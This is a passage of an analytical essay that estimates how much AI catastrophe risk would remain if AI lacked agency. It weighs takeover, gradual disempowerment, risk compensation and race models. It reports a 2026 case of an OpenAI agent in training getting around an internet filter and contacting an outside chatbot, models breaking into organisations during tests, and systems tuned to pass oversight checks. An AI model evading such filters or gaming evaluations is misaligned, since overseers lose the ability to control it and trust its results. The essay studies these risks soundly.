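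The fake videos and badly designed trading programs in Kasirzadeh's scenario don't require AI agents. But the scenario also includes agents that adapt their manipulation to each person, and networks of hijacked devices that have developed "agentic abilities". In it, the promised new jobs never appear in large numbers because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Without agents, people would have to do more of that maintenance and development, and the disruptions would probably be smaller.

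Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but the step from a global collapse to a permanent one is the weakest part of her argument. Tighter connections don't explain why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and most economies did recover from the pandemic.

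Bales explains more fully how the harms could make each other worse. Some would reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Rising inequality could leave ambitious people unable to join the elite, and they might try to overthrow it. Frequent attacks could exhaust governments and hospitals, as COVID-19 did at its peaks in Britain. Wealthy people might do little because private hospitals and gated communities protected them, and disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what was wrong. Bales claims only that this "polycrisis" is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, and he notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms.

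He assumes that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions, but that more limited agents become common, such as drones that pursue targets flexibly and an AI chief executive. Under these assumptions, he sees three routes to existential catastrophe. The first is an AI takeover, which can't happen without agents. The second is "systemic control loss", where competition leads the most powerful groups to let AI make most of their decisions. The third is extreme concentration of power, which would be harder without autonomous armies, though surveillance would still help.

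Bales also argues that AI agents could take over more easily if society were already in crisis. Without agents, those societies might still fall to a pandemic or a nuclear war. If half of the 6 points come from such futures, and a tenth of those would end in another catastrophe instead, 0.3 points would be added back to the probability of catastrophe.

### An economy that doesn't need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most of the money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less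 reason to do so.

Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief. Governments that relied on taxes from AI companies might neglect their citizens, as governments that rely on oil revenue sometimes do.

In the milder outcome that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of an economy that grows by building things that are no use to them. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford the necessities of life.

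The paper's conclusion says that this could happen without any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions would only be following their own incentives. If that is right, all of this risk remains even if AI has no agency.

### Would people notice and stop it?

Slow harms give people time to respond. Ngo expects people to stop using a technology in ways that are bad for humanity, and thinks an unprecedented harm should attract unprecedented support for preventing it. Governments already regulate finance and health care heavily to reduce much smaller risks. He points out that the biggest technology companies have huge cash reserves, so competition doesn't force them to adopt every profitable but dangerous practice.

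*Gradual Disempowerment* replies that solving the problem in one place can make it worse in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, nobody starves, but people depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Christiano, replying to Ngo, finds it plausible that large investments in controlling AI will begin only five to ten years before change becomes explosively fast.

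People also need a reliable way to tell when something is wrong. A city might train its policing system on monthly crime reports, then check the results with a careful survey of victims every few years. Ngo expects such checks to expose a system that only looks successful, because nobody has trained it to pass them and because thousands of people would study the most powerful systems. Christiano expects developers to search for systems that do well on these checks too. The survey would then gradually become another target, and a good result would be weaker evidence that people were safe.

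This disagreement matters most if the harm weakens people's ability to correct it. If people have a 10% chance each year of reversing the trend, they have a 96% chance of doing so within 30 years. But if that yearly chance shrinks by a tenth every year because people keep losing influence, they have only a 63% chance within 30 years. Waiting longer would raise it only to about 64%.

People can also notice a harm and fail to stop it, as with climate change, which Kasirzadeh compares to the accumulative risk she describes. But a world without agents would probably be closer to the 96% case, because governments and companies would still need workers who can strike and officials who can refuse. The objection also doesn't help with fast accidents, since nobody could have called back the missiles if Petrov's superiors had launched them.

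### Could tools replace enough people?

Companies can follow their incentives without any AI having goals of its own, but they can't replace their staff unless AI can do the work. Much of that work is getting around obstacles. When a driver is ill, a delivery manager has to find another driver or persuade the customer to wait. A non-agentic system could predict demand, plan the route and draft the apology, but a person would still have to make sure that the parcel arrived. No AI has to seek power, so the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* is plausible about motives. It is much less plausible about labour, because a great many AIs would have to do whole jobs.

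In a simplified model from the same paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse later, before AI can do everything. A world without AI agents might never get past the early stage. Bales similarly notes that automation can increase demand for people to do what machines can't, and can create new work, as computers did with IT support.

Also, an economy that needed no people would probably have agency. If Critch's automated companies could replace a blocked supplier and keep producing when a government tried to close them, the network as a whole would have behavioural agency, which the forecaster has already ruled out.

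Some of the risk would remain even if AI had no agency. Oil has no agency, yet it has made some governments less dependent on their citizens, and non-agentic AI could do the same if it earned large profits with few workers. People could also keep their jobs but stop using their own judgement. If a judge always accepts the sentence a system recommends, the system has in effect made the decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who rely on AI in this way to choose and write laws, and even to learn what the law is. If many governments relied on the same flawed system, they could all make the same mistake, but they could stop following its advice as long as they still knew how to manage without it.

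Suppose 0.6 of the forecaster's 1 percentage point for structural failure requires AI that can replace people. Ruling out agency then removes that 0.6 as well, lowering the estimate to 3.4% instead of 4%. Adding the 0.3 points from societies already in crisis would bring it to 3.7%.

### How each account changes without agents

The table assumes that AI remains highly capable but never acquires behavioural agency.

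| Account | Agency it assumes in AI | Probability without agents | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | None | About the same, possibly a little higher | Agents can't cause accidents, but tools can't look for a second source when their data are wrong |
| Structural risk | None | About the same, possibly a little lower | People and organisations still compete, though perhaps for a smaller prize |
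| Easy-to-measure goals | Systems that adapt their behaviour to reach goals | Much lower | Tools don't steer the future by themselves, and people can change the measures |
| Agent-agnostic processes | Automated companies that can run without people | Much lower for extinction | People have to fill the roles, and an economy they run needs them alive |
| Accumulative risk | Some agents among many other systems | Somewhat lower | Disinformation and surveillance remain, but cyberattacks and job losses shrink |
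| Polycrisis | Many agents with limited aims | Lower | Takeover becomes impossible and AI makes fewer decisions, but a weakened society is still vulnerable to other disasters |
| Gradual disempowerment | No power-seeking, but systems that can do whole jobs | Much lower | Companies and governments still need people, though they may follow AI advice too readily |

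## Would people take more risk if they believed AI had no agency?

The estimates for misuse, accidents and structural failure are mostly based on the assumption that people would be about as careful with non-agentic AI as with other AI. But much of the caution about AI comes from a fear of losing control of it. Without that fear, people might test AI systems less and trust them with more.

How much risk people take depends on what they believe about AI agency, whether or not they are right. A company that thinks its models might escape will guard them even if they can't escape. If AI lacks agency, the forecaster's 6 points for escaped agents disappear whether or not anyone realises it. But precautions against agents also give some protection against the other 4 points of risk, and those 4 may grow if everyone realises that AI lacks agency, because people may drop these precautions. If people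 wrongly believe that AI lacks agency, the 6 points may grow.

If AI durably lacked agency, people would probably notice after enough years without an escape. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe given no agency should therefore allow for their reaction, even though one forecaster's change of mind doesn't change how everyone else behaves.

### What drivers did with safer cars

Economists call it risk compensation when people who feel safer take more risks, which uses up some of the added safety. In the classic example, the US government made seat belts, padded instrument panels and several other car safety features compulsory in the 1960s (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He thought the rules saved people inside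 cars but led drivers to take more risks and kill more people outside them.

Later studies mostly found a smaller effect or none. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and associated the federal standards with far fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, associated the stricter kind of seat-belt law with 5–9% fewer occupant deaths. The seat-belt result doesn't refute Peltzman, who expected occupants to benefit, but Robertson's result for pedestrians is much harder to reconcile with Peltzman's theory.

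Face masks provided a more recent test during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people worried that masks would make their wearers careless about keeping their distance. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against this. People kept less distance when someone wore a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept as much distance or more in 5 of 6 field experiments.

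One of the laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue. People kept about the same distance from someone in a mask, and stood further from someone without one. The difference may therefore come from extra caution around unmasked people rather than carelessness around masked ones. Similarly, if fear of agents makes people unusually careful with AI, losing that fear might only return them to the care they take with other software.

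Reassurance about agents would increase misuse or accidents only if it made people careless about those dangers too. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a similar effect. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task where a helmet could not protect them. But this was one experiment, and its participants had not consciously concluded that they were safe. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, describes a study of real crashes in which adjusting for risk compensation barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets.

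### When competitors spend safety on performance

Ordinary drivers gain little by going slightly faster, but a racing driver who does so might win the race. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for large risk compensation effects is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. An AI company that competes for customers may be more like the racing driver.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes one of the formal models of AI races developed by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and several co-authors. In this model, companies choose how powerful a system to build, and more powerful systems are riskier. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build the same system at a lower risk or a more powerful one at the old risk. Competition pushes it toward the more powerful system, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.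 But if a company already builds the most powerful system it can afford, a breakthrough makes that system safer. Companies that now limit their systems' power out of caution are therefore the most likely to respond to reassurance by building more powerful ones.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, show how a safety improvement can increase the total risk. In their model, two states race to deploy a technology that would give either a decisive advantage. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can win without any risk.

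In one example, the leader starts at the second level and its rival at the first, and each has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level. Losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states wait. There is a 57% chance that the leader reaches the third level before its rival catches up, in which case nobody is harmed. Otherwise the states tie at the second level and both deploy the weaker version, which has a 5% chance of disaster per use. About 9% of ties lead to a disaster, so the total risk is 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4%.

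If engineers reduce the 21% to 16%, waiting is no longer worth it. Both states then deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the total risk rises to about 17%. The same parameters give the other totals in the table.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What both states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Wait | 4% |
| 16% | Deploy at once | 17% |
| 6% | Deploy at once | 6% |
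| 21%, but both believe it is 16% | Deploy at once | 22% |

The last row shows the harm false reassurance can do. The technology is no safer than in the first row, but the states stop waiting because they believe it is safer.

The jump from 4% to 17% depends on the states having only a few options, so that a small change in risk can make them deploy instead of wait. Modeling Cooperation thinks a rise in total risk is "highly unlikely" in practice, although it can happen in its related model. More plausibly, competitors would take extra risks that offset part of the added safety, or perhaps all of it.

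### What might change for AI

People who believed AI had no agency might use it more widely, test it less and restrict it less. Suppose a power company keeps staff who can run the grid by hand in case an AI agent seizes the controls. If the company stops worrying about agents, it might let those staff go, and an ordinary software fault could then cause a longer blackout. An AI company that spends a month testing for hidden goals will probably find other faults too, which it might miss if it skipped those tests. A government that relaxed its rules on who can obtain a model would make the model easier for terrorists to get.

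Some precautions protect only against AI with agency. Skipping tests of whether a system resists being switched off, for example, would not help terrorists misuse it. If people believed AI had no agency, the risks of misuse, accidents and structural failure would therefore grow only to the extent that people dropped precautions that also guard against them.

For the forecaster, those other risks total 4 points. If reassurance led people to use AI a quarter more widely in dangerous settings, and the risks grew in proportion, they would total 5 points and the returned fraction *r* would be about 0.17. The other risks would have to grow by 75% to bring back half of the 6 points. They would have to exceed two and a half times their present size to push the whole estimate above 10%, as in the race where a safety improvement backfires.

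An experiment suggests that people in a race may respond more to their rivals than to the level of danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

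People in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe option about equally often. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one, and players who had fallen behind were also more likely to take the risk. If AI companies behave similarly, reassurance might change their behaviour less than a rival's new product would. However, the findings about rivals came from exploratory analyses, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risks. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10% group than in the other two, and ruling out agency could resemble a fall from 60% to 10% more than one from 90% to 60%. The similarity between the two high-risk groups is therefore limited evidence that ruling out agency would not increase risk-taking.

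### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 are some evidence that visible failures lead to precautions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

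If AI could not act by itself, these failures would not have happened, and the companies would have had less reason to stop and look for weaknesses. The remaining warnings might be harder to see, because a criminal who gets help from a chatbot will try to hide it, and a fault in a widely used program may go unnoticed until an emergency. Precautions against misuse and accidents could then be weaker or come later.

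The pauses are only indirect evidence for this. The companies may also have wanted to protect their reputations or avoid stricter regulation. Much of what they paused was dangerous because the models were acting by themselves, so the pauses probably did little to stop people from misusing models that were already on sale. Companies also take some precautions without waiting for a disaster. For example, they normally filter out dangerous answers about biology.

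People who deny that AI has agency aren't necessarily complacent. Newport and Khlaaf both blamed the Hugging Face incident on the people who ran the tests, and Newport wanted companies to stop such experiments. But they were responding to an incident that had already happened, so their reaction doesn't show how careful the public would be after years without one.

### Why people might become safer

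Believing that AI has no agency could reduce other risks. Researchers who now study how to control AI agents could work on detecting engineered viruses or making hospital software more reliable. Governments could write rules for misuse and accidents without first settling whether AI might take over. Some of this work might only replace what companies would have done themselves, which *Notes on risk compensation* calls crowding out.

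Non-agentic systems would be less useful, so companies might deploy them less even if they trusted them completely. *Notes on risk compensation* similarly argues that airlines have little to gain by giving up safety for speed, because flying recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money.

Companies and governments might also be less willing to sacrifice safety to win a race for a less useful technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model this tradeoff. Each of two states chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is its research ability minus *s*, so greater safety makes it less likely to win. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both. The outcome also depends on η, which measures how bad it is to lose to a rival whose technology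 works, and *m*, which measures how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

Suppose both states have the same ability and know it. If one gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of losing is worth η*s*, so the gain is η*sm*/4. The cost is 1/2, because the state has an even chance of winning and having to use the less safe technology. The two balance when

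*s* = 2/(η*m*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *m* = 5 and η = 0.5, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the stakes fall by a tenth, so that η is 0.45, safety rises to 0.89 and the chance of disaster falls to 11%. In this model, a small reduction in the prize nearly halves the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that the prize drives most of the racing. In Gan's model, three competing AI companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a rule that bound them all would stretch it to 69 months. The probability of catastrophe is much higher in the race than under the rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% of it if the chance is 25%.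 Gan fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed, so these figures are illustrative.

But the catastrophe in Gan's model comes from misaligned AI, and fear of it is the companies' only reason to slow down. Believing that AI has no agency would therefore remove that reason as well as shrink the prize. Gan describes a related model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which low risk lets a race continue indefinitely and high risk rules it out. Companies could race harder for a smaller prize if they thought they had little to fear.

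Nobody appears to have measured how much people's behaviour would change if they believed AI had no agency. *Notes on risk compensation* doesn't guess whether risk compensation in AI is large or small. The studies of cars and masks suggest that risk compensation would bring back only a small part of the 6 points, but drivers and mask-wearers weren't trying to beat a rival. The race models allow a much larger effect, though their results depend heavily on numbers their authors chose.
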